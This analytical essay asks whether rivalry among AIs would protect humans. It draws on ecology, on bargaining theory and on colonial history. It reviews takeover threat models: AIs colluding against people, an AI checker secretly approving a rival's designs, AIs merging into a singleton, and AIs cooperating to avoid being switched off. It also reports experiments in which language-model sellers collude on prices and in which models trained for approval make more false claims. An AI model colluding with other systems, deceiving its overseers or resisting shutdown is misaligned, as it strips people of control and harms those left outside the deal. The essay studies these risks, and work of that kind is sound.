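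We can't attribute the decline to rivalry itself, because peoples at peace also hunted and farmed, and a single world empire might have cleared just as much forest. But thousands of years of war clearly didn't cancel the effect. Wild animals usually couldn't defend land as well as an armed neighbour could. Where the neighbours were also weak, as in many colonial conquests, people took land from the animals and the neighbours alike.

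The total is also a poor guide to how outsiders fare. Cattle now make up 38% of all mammal mass because people find them useful, but the cattle have no say in how they live.

### Whether selection raises the total

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the biophysicist Alfred Lotka offered a general reason why competition might have such effects. He starts from the idea that living things compete for available energy, so those better at capturing and using it will spread. If they only take energy from their rivals, the total flowing through living things stays the same. But if some energy is going unused, selection also favours any organism that can tap it, and the total rises. Lotka concluded that selection tends to make this total as large as the constraints allow.

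Suppose two equally efficient species each capture 50 units of energy in a meadow that offers 150. The remaining 50 units are easy to capture because no rival is competing for them. A variant of either species that can capture 10 of them will spread, even if the other species loses nothing. The next such variant may come from the other species, and after enough of these variants, little energy will be left unused.

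Lotka qualified his principle. Selection can work only on the variants that arise, and he thought it probable, but not certain, that suitable ones would eventually arise. Where the energy supply is fixed, he expected the organism that used energy most efficiently to win. He also left open what "compatible with the constraints" meant. This is a serious gap, because a defender of the principle could explain away any shortfall by citing a constraint.

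In *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, Bettencourt argues that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. That seems too strong, because physics requires organisms to obtain energy but doesn't guarantee that those obtaining the most will leave the most descendants. Sloths, for example, do well on a poor diet by using very little energy. *Power and Efficiency in Living Systems* discusses internal and environmental factors that keep organisms from reaching maximal power. *What did Lotka really say?* finds that Lotka's principle matches later principles about entropy only under rather stringent extra conditions.

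Human history partly fits Lotka's principle. People raised the total mass of mammals by using fossil fuels, fertilizer and faster-growing crops, which gave them energy that no wild mammal could use. But Bar-On and colleagues also report that the total mass of plants has roughly halved since civilization began, a loss of about 450 gigatons of carbon, compared with a gain of about 0.13 gigatons in mammals. Lotka's principle can allow for this because it concerns the flow of energy, and a smaller mass of plants can carry a larger flow if the plants grow and die faster. In Lotka's example, farmers who found a way to grow two crops a year could feed twice as many people without having more crops in the fields at any one time.

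The simulated trees are a problem for Van Valen's version of the idea. *Energy and Evolution* proposed that selection maximizes the energy organisms use for growth and reproduction. If this applied to a whole forest, competing trees shouldn't grow so much less than they could. The trees are less of a problem for Lotka's version, since his total includes the energy they spend keeping their trunks alive.

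The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij's theory of escalation is about danger rather than energy. In *Evolution and Escalation* (1987), Vermeij argued that enemies do most to shape an organism's evolution, and that both predators and their victims' defences have become more formidable over hundreds of millions of years. For example, as shell-crushing crabs and fishes spread during the age of the dinosaurs, many snails evolved thicker shells with narrower openings. Some animals with poor defences, such as stalked sea lilies, disappeared from shallow water but survived in deep water. The theory is worrying for outsiders because it suggests that an arms race can make a place too dangerous for a species that took no part in it.

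Joshua Madin and colleagues tested the theory of escalation against a global set of marine fossils in 2006. Carnivores had become relatively more common over time, and so had animals that burrow or move about, as the theory predicts. But the only links between these trends that might suggest one drove another could also come from differences in how well fossils survive. The local evidence from shells is therefore stronger than the evidence that escalation has steered life as a whole.

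### Predators that spare plants

Conflict between animals can also protect a third party. In 1960 the ecologists Nelson Hairston, Frederick Smith and Lawrence Slobodkin proposed that the land is green because predators keep plant-eaters too scarce to strip it, an idea others later called the green world hypothesis.

The best-known test is in Yellowstone, where wolves returned in 1995. Wolves kill elk, and elk eat young willows. In 2025 Ripple and colleagues reported that the volume of willow crowns had grown by about 1,500%, and argued that this was one of the strongest effects of its kind anywhere. MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues rejected that conclusion in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade*.

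Part of the dispute is about how to measure a willow. A 1,500% rise in crown volume means 16 times the volume, but a willow that kept its shape would need to grow only about 2.5 times as tall, because volume depends on the cube of height. Ripple defended crown volume as a good three-dimensional measure of recovery, according to IFLScience's *Yellowstone's Wolves and the Controversy Racking Ecologists Right Now*. Other researchers used height data from the same willows, along with a long field experiment, and found a fairly weak effect. The critics also objected that Ripple's team had left out human hunting. They don't deny that predators helped, but MacNulty told ScienceAlert that the evidence supports a weaker effect than Ripple's team claimed.

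Predators can also help other animals. Large carnivores seem to reduce the numbers of smaller ones across North America by about 18% on average, according to an analysis described by UC Santa Cruz, and pronghorns have benefited where returning carnivores reduced coyote numbers.

Wolves may protect willows because they eat the elk that browse on the trees and don't eat willow themselves. The calculator and the blocker both run on electricity, so they are more like two herds of elk. If the blocker seized the calculator's chips, it would probably use them, and they would still draw power. To protect the town as wolves may protect willows, an AI would have to shut down its rivals' machines and need little electricity itself.

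### Game in the land between enemies

War between two groups that want the same resource can also protect it, if the fighting makes the resource dangerous to collect. On 29 August 1806, on his way home from the Pacific, the explorer William Clark saw about 20,000 bison on a plain beside the Missouri River. He wrote in *Journal Entry* that he had found the largest numbers of wild animals in the country between nations at war with each other.

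Flores's *Bison Ecology and Bison Diplomacy* (1991) describes several such buffer zones on the Great Plains, including one between the Arkansas and North Canadian rivers. Neither side lived there and both hunted there only lightly, so the herds grew. Hunters stayed away because they might meet an enemy, not because they wanted to conserve bison.

The bison lost this protection when the tribes made peace. In 1840 the Comanches and Kiowas made peace with the Cheyennes and Arapahoes, and the land between them became a shared hunting ground. The bison couldn't keep up with the hunting, according to the National Park Service's *What Happened to the Bison?* (2021). Newton's *Native Place Environment and the Trade Fort* (2012) describes another peace, between the Cheyennes and parties of Pawnees and Arikaras. A US colonel who encouraged it thought it would help all of them by opening a large country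 full of bison where they could hunt safely.

The peace of 1840 was only one cause of the bison's decline. The Southern Plains began to dry out around 1846, horses competed with bison for grass, and the US government moved tens of thousands of eastern Indians to the edge of the Plains. In the interview *Bison in Decline*, Flores adds that some tribes were killing about three times as many bison as they needed for themselves, in order to sell the robes.

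Researchers also disagree about how much the buffer zones explain. Paul Martin and Christine Szuter compared how much game Clark's expedition killed in different regions. In the autumn of 1805, the party killed 0.56 large animals a day along the Columbia River, where people hunted year-round. The next summer, it killed 6.4 a day in what Martin and Szuter called a war zone along the Yellowstone and upper Missouri.

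In *The Late Prehistoric–Early Historic Game Sink in the Northwestern United States*, Lyman and Wolverton (2002) counted the kills again and found no sharp boundary. Game varied greatly within the war zone, and the expedition's other leader, Meriwether Lewis, had described bison as scarce in the middle of it. The number of kills also depended on how hard the party was hunting. Archaeological remains suggest that bison were abundant in eastern Washington only during a cooler, wetter period, long before horses or guns arrived. Lyman and Wolverton accept that hunting mattered, but think climate, habitat and the animals' earlier history did too.

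One modern refuge of this kind is the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea, which is rich in wildlife compared with the land around it, according to Oregon State University. But few modern wars leave an empty strip between two armies. In a 2018 *Nature* study, Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle examined populations of large plant-eating mammals in Africa's protected areas between 1946 and 2010. Populations were stable in peacetime and tended to shrink with as little as one year of conflict every few decades. The frequency of conflict predicted the trend better than any other factor they considered, although populations rarely collapsed completely.

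The African study is better evidence about war in general, since it covers many places over 65 years, while the buffer zones are a handful of cases that people recorded because they were striking. The two are consistent if we consider how war changed the risks and rewards of hunting. On the Plains, nearby enemies made hunting more dangerous. In many African wars, hunting became easier and more rewarding because soldiers needed meat, ivory paid for weapons, and park rangers fled.

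### From species to agents

A species is a population rather than an agent, and its members often compete hardest with each other, as trees of the same kind do for light. The biosphere therefore shows that effects can add up when nobody intends them to, which supports the arrow model. The biosphere is weaker evidence about agents that can see the total changing and respond to it.

Every living thing descends from ancestors that captured enough energy to reproduce, so selection has removed almost everything that failed to seek energy. AIs with arbitrary goals wouldn't have gone through this selection unless customers and investors paid for more copies of whichever systems grew fastest. Lotka's argument applies to AIs under that kind of pressure but has little bearing on others.

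Because selection has no foresight, cyanobacteria couldn't hold back their oxygen to spare their neighbours. An AI could predict a harmful side effect, but whether it acted on the prediction would depend on its goal. The calculator has a reason to keep its own machines cool, but not to keep the river cool for the town's fish. Foresight also removes one of Lotka's doubts. Organisms have to wait for a chance variation that lets them use a new source of energy, while an AI can look for a new source and design the equipment to collect it. The outsiders would then have much less time to adapt than life had after the air filled with oxygen.

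Unlike trees, which can't agree to stay short, people can sign treaties, and perhaps AIs could too. Governments banned commercial hunting of the great whales about 40 years ago, which protected animals that had no part in the negotiations. By then most of the whales were gone, and they have recovered only partially. The peace of 1840 between rival Plains tribes brought more hunters to the bison. A treaty between rivals helps outsiders if it limits what the rivals take, but it may harm them if it only stops the fighting.

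The analogy suggests that rivals with no common aim can transform a world they share when taking from outsiders is easier than taking from each other. It doesn't show that competition always increases the total taken, because willows and bison did better where one rival mainly ate the other, or where hunting meant risking an ambush. Electricity today looks more like the usual case, where taking from outsiders is easier. Power companies will sell to both the calculator and the blocker, and buying another megawatt is much easier than breaking into a well-defended data centre. That could change if each system began attacking every power station the other connected to. The town might then keep its electricity for a while, as long as the attacks spared its own lines.

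## Whether rival AIs would strike bargains that exclude humans

Rivals that can negotiate can agree to divide what an outsider holds instead of fighting over it or stopping each other from taking it. Several writers on AI risk expect powerful AIs to do this, which would defeat any plan to keep people safe by setting AIs against each other.

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) makes this claim most strongly, arguing that 20 superintelligent systems with different goals would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". Each system would only need to predict whether the others would keep a deal, which it might do by reasoning about their code. People can't reliably reason about the code of a superintelligent system, so they couldn't join these deals.

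In Yudkowsky's example, developers ask one AI to design microscopic machines and another to check the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its work. Or its design could contain hidden code for a new AI that would divide the universe between them. The checker would recognize the offer, but people wouldn't.

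Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a balance of power between AIs wouldn't help people if the AIs were willing to coordinate against them. The danger would then depend on how many AIs there were in total and what they controlled. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first AI with human-level skills could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. This shows how dangerous coordination would be, but not how likely it is, because Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate. He says only that they would have many ways to do it, such as emailing each other.

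Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI risk, thinks people could lose out even if the AIs weren't superhuman at prediction, because powerful parties usually talk to each other much more than to weak ones. Ruthenis imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonizing nations off against each other. The nations meet each other all the time but meet the tribe only occasionally, so they soon learn what the tribe is planning, and each can make the other a better offer than the tribe can. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* recounts a similar case, the Scramble for Africa, in which European states divided the continent by negotiating among themselves. Many of those states later fought each other in the First World War, but Africans did not get their land back as a result.

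### Comparing a fight with a split

Suppose two equally strong AIs both want 40 units of land that people hold and can't defend. If they fight over it, each spends 10 units of resources for an even chance of getting all 40. If they block each other, each spends 5 units and neither gets any land.

| What the AIs do | Each AI's expected gain | Land people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Block each other | −5 | 40 |
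| Fight over the land | 10 | 0 |
| Divide the land equally | 20 | 0 |

Both AIs do best by dividing the land. They would also prefer many unequal divisions to a fight, since either AI is better off with any share above 10 units. People lose all their land whether the AIs fight or agree, so a bargain hurts people most if the AIs would otherwise have blocked each other. Optimists about a multipolar world are counting on the AIs to block each other.

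A and B could also take 15 units each and leave people 10, and both would still prefer this to fighting. But they would have no reason to accept it over an equal split between themselves unless people could offer or withhold something worth at least 5 units to each of them.

The calculator and the blocker might prefer a truce, even though every digit of pi computed helps the calculator and hurts the blocker. Suppose the calculator values computing half the digits 70% as much as computing all of them, and the blocker values preventing half 70% as much as preventing all. A winner-take-all fight with even odds is worth 50% to each, while an agreement to compute half the digits is worth 70% to each. They would have nothing to gain from a truce only if their values were exact opposites, so that each digit helped the calculator by as much as it hurt the blocker.

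### Merging instead of trading

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that AIs might combine their goals as well as their resources. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which means haggling and enforcing contracts, or merge, which makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the new company works for its owners. Dai thought that AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their goals, then giving it everything they owned. Each would only have to check that the new AI had the agreed goal, which seems much easier than checking what code an existing AI is running.

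Dai concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. That would end the multipolar world without conquest and leave no separate AIs to block one another's gains.

The AIs would have to choose the combined goal carefully. Suppose the merged AI has 100 kilograms of steel, and each kilogram makes either 1,000 paperclips or 2,000 staples. If it values a paperclip and a staple equally, it will make 200,000 staples and no paperclips, so the AI that wanted paperclips would have been foolish to agree. If it instead maximizes the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of staples, it will use half the steel for each. Under either goal, it has no reason to leave steel for people.

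In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai points out a problem for AI safety. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't, since the two would disagree about whether to let people change the merged AI. If merging gives AIs a large advantage, those that people can still control would fall behind.

Current language models can't merge in this way. They may not have stable goals, and nobody knows how to find a model's goals among its billions of numbers and average them with another model's. Future AIs might have goals that are easier to isolate, or they might be able to find and average those goals themselves. Dai's proposal is therefore a possibility to plan for rather than a prediction based on how AI works now.

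### The dispute over collusion

Drexler thinks people can prevent AIs from colluding, and restates the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Collusion becomes harder when there are more systems, when they have different knowledge and conflicting roles, and when a single defector can ruin the plan. It is also harder when they can't communicate freely and each makes a single decision instead of dealing with the others repeatedly. Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way, such as getting more reliable answers.

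Suppose a group of AIs checks a dangerous plan, and one honest report is enough to stop it. If each AI has a 10% chance of reporting the plan, independently of the others, the plan gets past five checkers 59% of the time, 20 checkers 12% of the time, and 50 checkers about 0.5% of the time. But if the checkers all make the same decision, as AIs with similar training might, the plan gets through 90% of the time however many checkers there are.

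When Drexler published the argument online in 2022, Yudkowsky replied that AIs much smarter than people would look for any strategy that left them all better off, and could find one unless their goals were exact opposites. When someone suggested deliberately giving some of the AIs exactly opposite goals, Yudkowsky answered that this would take far more control over an AI's goals than developers have.

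Drexler objected that this reply treats every highly capable system as an agent with its own plans, although a system can be superhuman at a task without having any. Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked how they would protect the world from stronger ones built a few months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker AIs to prepare defences in advance.

Other commenters argued about whether the AIs would be playing a constant-sum game. One claimed that two AIs that want to rebuild the universe in different ways must be playing one, so any alliance would last only until one AI could overpower the other. Another pointed out that people might switch both off. If each AI values getting the universe at 1 and anything else at 0, the payoffs add to 1 when either AI wins but to 0 when people switch both off, so the game isn't constant-sum. Each AI would rather have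 an even chance at the universe than be switched off, so they have a reason to cooperate against people first.

The first commenter replied that people are a third player. In the commenter's view, somebody always ends up with the universe, so the total is constant, and an AI could just as well ally with people against the other AI.

The second commenter is right that the game between the two AIs isn't constant-sum, since both can gain from what people hold. Counting people as a third player makes the total constant but doesn't protect them, because any two players can still gain at the expense of the third. Those two could also be one of the AIs and people. But the AI would be equally likely to ally with people or with the other AI only if people were as useful to it, and as easy for it to predict, as the other AI, which Yudkowsky and Ruthenis deny.

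Drexler seems right that some groups of AIs wouldn't collude. The claim is most convincing for systems that answer one question at a time, remember little and own nothing. It is much less convincing for the calculator and the blocker, which have lasting goals, hold resources and deal with each other repeatedly. Yudkowsky is right that such agents would usually have something to gain from a deal. But people often fail to make deals that would benefit everyone involved, and AIs might fail too.

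The claim about the 20 superintelligent systems also assumes that none of them cares about people. One commenter expected at least a few to care somewhat, and those AIs might bargain on people's behalf.

### Why a profitable bargain might fail

A bargain between AIs can fail because they can't check what they are getting. One AI might verify every line of a merged AI's code and still not know whether the other had kept back a hidden copy of itself and a few thousand chips. Software is easy to copy, so a hidden copy would probably be harder to rule out than a company's hidden bank account. The two could reduce the risk by handing over their resources in many small steps, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped. But this would help only with resources that both knew about.

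Even a fair and transparent agreement needs something to enforce it. In an example adapted from Dai, A would win a war against B 90% of the time, but war would harm both. They could avoid that harm by drawing lots, with A given a 90% chance of winning. But if A lost the draw, it could still attack, and again win 90% of the time. B's chance of staying independent would fall from 10% to 1%, so B should refuse unless something would force A to accept the result.

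Changes in strength cause a similar problem. Suppose that A and B are equally strong, that the winner of a war would get 100 units of resources, and that each side would lose 10 units by fighting. Each now expects to gain 40 from a war, so both would prefer an equal split. But if A is improving faster and would win 80% of the time next year, it could then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war and would demand at least that much in any new agreement. B would get 30 at most, so B does better by fighting now for an expected 40.

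A merger could solve this. If both handed everything over now to an AI that gave their goals equal weight, A's faster improvement would no longer matter. A should accept too, since 50 is better than the 40 it would get if B attacked. This may be the strongest argument for expecting AIs to merge, but it requires them to merge before either trusts the other very much. Dai also noted that AIs that change their own goals instead of building a new AI might need a trusted third party to check the changes, which they wouldn't have if only two groups were left.

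People could also try to break up a bargain by rewarding AIs for reporting it, as Brin proposes. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares this to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children, who use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who exposes a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. In the land example, A expects 20 units from the split, so people would have to offer it more than that and be able to deliver it.

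### Pricing programs that avoid competing

In experiments, AI systems acting as rival sellers already keep prices high together, gaining at the expense of customers outside the arrangement.

The sellers don't have to communicate if each can see the other's prices and expects to meet it again. Suppose that two sellers each earn 50 a round at a high price and 30 at the competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. A seller that undercuts the other earns 80 once, after which both charge the competitive price forever. If a profit next round counts γ times as much as one now, keeping the price high pays better when

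50 ÷ (1 − γ) > 80 + 30γ ÷ (1 − γ)

which means that γ must be above 0.6. Both sellers have to be this patient, because either can start a price war.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn this kind of strategy by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and gradually corrects it. In 1,000 simulated sessions for each version of the experiment, they typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below a monopolist's. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The effect weakened with more competitors but was still substantial with three or four. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning,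 which made it doubtful that real companies would see the same thing.

Language models can arrive at high prices without such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy was given past prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also an AI. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both.

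One set of instructions reminded the model that it would usually sell more by charging less than its competitor, and prices were lower in those runs. The other only repeated the importance of profit, and it led to profits close to a monopolist's. In the runs with higher prices, the models also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected their decisions, Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced a model's notes with ones that recommended avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. A later version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

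Models can make explicit agreements when they can communicate. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, trading agents in a simulated auction were instructed to maximize their total profit and could use an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels and set minimum prices without being told to collude. One seller proposed an exact price for everyone to ask in the next round. The instructions described each agent as purely a tool for carrying out trades, which may have made the models less likely to consider whether price fixing was legal.

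Instead of fixing prices, rivals can also divide a market, which is closer to dividing up what people own. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which language models ran firms that sold several products. The models could remember past rounds but not talk to each other, and their firms came to specialize in different products.

### When the collusion broke down

These experiments mostly used similar agents, so they didn't test Drexler's claim that diversity makes collusion fragile. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They made the sellers patient or short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to maximize profit. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

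| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | About 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
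| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Several of Drexler's conditions did weaken collusion. Prices rose much less when the sellers had different time horizons or information, or when there were five of them. The language models and the Q-learning programs never sustained collusion with each other within 1,000 rounds, apparently because the programs couldn't interpret the models' attempts to signal cooperation.

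But a difference in ability hardly mattered. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to settle. Adding a third seller raised prices further, and customers benefited from more sellers only once there were at least four. With partial diversity, customers still paid 7% to 10% more than under full competition.

Different roles don't always prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso in which online platforms and their sellers learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. Their interests partly conflict, but both could gain at the shoppers' expense.

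Some evidence comes from real markets. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing software raised petrol stations' profit margins only where there was more than one station. If the software were just better at setting prices, we would expect it to help isolated stations too. According to Keppo and colleagues, the study also found that margins rose only when all the local competitors used such software.

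High prices may not require a strategy that resembles a bargain. *Learning to Charge More* shows that Q-learning sellers can get permanently stuck at high prices without communicating, sharing data or being instructed to collude. Tests that check whether sellers punish price cuts can miss this. Such pricing would also usually be legal, because high prices generally count as collusion under the law only if there was an agreement.

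The market experiments are better evidence about small, repeated bargains than about a conspiracy to take everything people own. A seller that cheats gains a little now and loses profits in later rounds, but an AI that cheats its partner during a takeover may never have to deal with that partner again. The sellers also all wanted profit and could measure it in the same unit. Rivals with goals as different as paperclips and staples would find it harder to tell whether a division was fair. But the calculator and the blocker would meet repeatedly in the electricity market, where conditions are more like those in the experiments.

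Even there, the effect on outsiders would depend on what the two agreed to. If they stopped outbidding each other and bought less electricity to keep the price down, the town's bills would fall and the power company would lose money. But they could also agree to shut the town out, as in the aquifer example.

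## Humans as kingmakers courted by competing AIs

When two rivals are evenly matched, a much weaker party can be a kingmaker, able to decide which of them wins. Suppose the calculator and the blocker each control almost half of a region's electricity, and the town owns one small power station. If the town's electricity would let either AI overpower the other, both have a reason to offer the town something for it, perhaps free heating or a promise never to touch the hospital's supply. Some people hope that humanity could hold this position among powerful AIs, and that even AIs with no concern for people would treat them well to win their support.

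### How two seats can matter as much as forty-nine

In a parliament of 100 seats, two large parties might hold 49 each and a small party 2. A majority needs 51, so no party can win alone, but any two can win together. The small party's votes are therefore as useful as either large party's.

In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure this kind of power. If parties join a coalition one at a time, a party's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Three parties can join in six orders, and here the second to arrive always completes the majority. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has a power of one third.

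The small party's power depends heavily on what the other two do:

| Situation | Large party A | Large party B | Small party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats 49, 49 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Same seats, but A and B can't win without the small party | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Seats 50, 48 and 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Seats 51, 47 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B merge | 1 between them | | 0 |

Moving two seats from B to A takes the small party from a third of the power to none, although it still has both its seats. The results are nearly the same on the Banzhaf index, which counts how many winning coalitions would lose if a given party left. The small party again has a third of the power when the seats are 49, 49 and 2, and none once A has 51. With seats of 50, 48 and 2, it has a fifth instead of a sixth.

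The second row is the case optimists hope for. If the calculator and the blocker could never work together, every winning side would have to include people. The index of one third assumes that the two large parties are as likely to join each other as to join the small one.

Power in this sense also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose the winning coalition divides 100 units of resources, and A and the small party agree to take 50 each. B, left with nothing, can offer the small party 60 and keep 40. A can then offer B an equal split, which B prefers to 40, and the small party gets nothing. Whatever the division, some pair could do better by making a different deal. A small party in a parliament can wait for the next coalition, but people bargaining with AIs might not get another chance if the last coalition to form could make its victory permanent.

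Humanity isn't a single party, either. If two people held the two seats and backed different sides, the result would be a 50–50 tie. Each AI could then try to win over one person with a small offer instead of making a good offer to both.

For people to have lasting influence as kingmakers, the AIs must stay close enough in strength for human help to matter. People must also keep something the AIs need and can't easily seize or replace, such as power stations, factories, money or the legal authority to approve a data centre. The winner must keep its promises after winning, which is hard to ensure when power is shifting. The AIs must not reach a settlement among themselves, though many writers expect them to. And people must be able to tell a good offer from a bad one.

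The influence could end if any one of these conditions failed. If the blocker built a solar farm much larger than the town's power station, the town would lose its bargaining position without anyone attacking it.

### The case for many AIs in the "polarity problem" draft

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are cautiously optimistic about people's place among several superintelligent AIs. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, they ask whether one such AI or many will shape the future, and which would be safer.

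Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have roughly a 10% chance of being safe. If many survive, about a tenth of them will advocate for humanity. Even if most are misaligned, people may still have influence as part of a coalition, as small states often do in international politics.

The argument about advocates assumes that the AIs' values are independent, but similar training could make them correlated. With 20 independent AIs, the chance that at least one shares humanity's values is 88%. Advocates also have to be strong enough to matter, and two AIs out of 20 might not be.

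The argument about coalitions doesn't need any AI to care about people, so it is closer to the hope that humans could be kingmakers. But small states usually have something to contribute, such as a harbour, a vote at the United Nations or land for a military base. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that autonomous superintelligent AIs would be more or less alone in shaping the future. If that is right, it is hard to see what people would contribute to a coalition.

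Their model also gives a reason to doubt that the AIs would stay evenly matched. In its simplest version, the first AI to become powerful prepares an attack while the second, which starts later, prepares a defence. One AI ends up alone if

time to attack < second AI's delay + time to defend

Suppose the second AI is 60 days behind the first and needs 3 days to defend itself. The first wins unless its attack takes more than 63 days. If the second is only 15 days behind and an attack takes 30, its defences are ready on day 18 and both survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that an attack may well take less time than building defences, or less time than the second AI needs to catch up. Either would be enough for a single AI to win. More than one AI is more likely to survive when there are many AIs and none knows whether it is ahead, because an AI that might be behind has more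 reason to defend itself than to attack.

The leading developers of late 2026 overtake each other within weeks, so the delay between them seems short. An attack on software could take even less time.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AIs. On balance, they still tentatively prefer many AIs to one.

### Peoples between rival powers

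The Iroquois Confederacy, whose lands lay between French Canada and the British colonies, held a kingmaker's position for about half a century. In 1701 it made peace with the French at Montreal and renewed its ties with the English at Albany, and it then stayed mostly neutral. Both empires sent it gifts and envoys because its warriors and its control of the routes inland could have decided a war between them.

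After Britain conquered Canada in 1760, its commander, Jeffery Amherst, soon cut back the gifts because there was no longer a French offer to match. The Iroquois kept some influence, and at Fort Stanwix in 1768 they used part of it to sell Britain a huge area south of the Ohio River, much of which the Shawnees and Cherokees used. So a group that succeeds as a kingmaker may still not protect anyone else.

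The American Revolution brought a new pair of rivals but split the confederacy. Most of the Oneidas and Tuscaroras sided with the Americans, and most of the other four nations sided with the British. In the peace treaty of 1783, Britain gave up its claims to the region without mentioning its Native allies. The Oneidas didn't do much better by backing the winner. The United States promised in 1784 to protect their land, but New York acquired nearly all of it over the following decades.

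The Tlaxcalans of central Mexico briefly had even more influence. They had long resisted the Aztec Empire, and in 1519 they fought the Spanish conquistador Hernán Cortés before joining him. The next year the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the Aztec capital, and the survivors retreated to Tlaxcala. Aztec envoys proposed an alliance against the Spaniards. The Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed Cortés's army, but they stayed with him. In 1521 about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies captured the capital.

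In return, the Spanish Crown let Tlaxcala keep its own government and didn't hand its people over to individual conquistadors, so it did better than many of its neighbours. But the Tlaxcalans had to pay tribute, though they claimed Cortés had promised they wouldn't. Over the following century, epidemics killed most of them and Spanish settlers took some of their land. In 1520 they had to choose between an enemy they had known for generations and newcomers they had known for about a year, and they had little way of knowing how many more Spaniards would come.

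Several non-aligned states did better during the Cold War. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain each helped India build steelworks. When the United States and Britain withdrew their offer to help fund Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt turned to the Soviet Union, which later financed it. The superpowers wanted votes, bases and trade from these states, and nuclear weapons made it too dangerous for either superpower to eliminate the other, so they kept competing for their support for decades.

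Other countries, such as Angola and Afghanistan, became battlefields instead. The superpowers also sometimes made deals affecting smaller states without involving them. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba without consulting Fidel Castro, although Cuba did benefit from the American promise not to invade.

Kokotajlo thinks colonial history is a warning about AI. European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of the world between them and subdued local peoples who had been their allies. He imagines a Native American adviser who expects, disastrously wrongly, to benefit from the same treaties and balance of power that protect European states from each other. Kokotajlo expects AIs to find a similar way to exclude people, even if the AIs have different designs, goals and owners, and even if people have told them to compete.

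The comparison could be too gloomy, because people today own nearly all the power stations and chip factories and can decide which AIs to build, which is a much stronger starting position than the Tlaxcalans had. It could also be too hopeful, because the British and the Spaniards depended on local food, guides and soldiers for a long time, while AIs might learn to do without human help much sooner. The Cold War seems to be the best case for kingmakers, because neither superpower could win and both continued to want what smaller states had. It offers little comfort if one AI can win, or if AIs can make for themselves what they once needed from people.

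### What competing for approval does to models

AI companies already compete for people's approval, which gives some evidence on whether people can judge what AIs offer them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played 20 people, who each chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of this audience preferred.

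The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. But the sales and election figures pair gains from one training run with harms from another. The next table gives gains and harms from the same training run, using the method that also trained the models to predict the audience's thoughts. The win rate is against the same model before training, so 50% would mean no gain.

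| Task and model | Win rate after training | Messages with false claims, before | Messages with false claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

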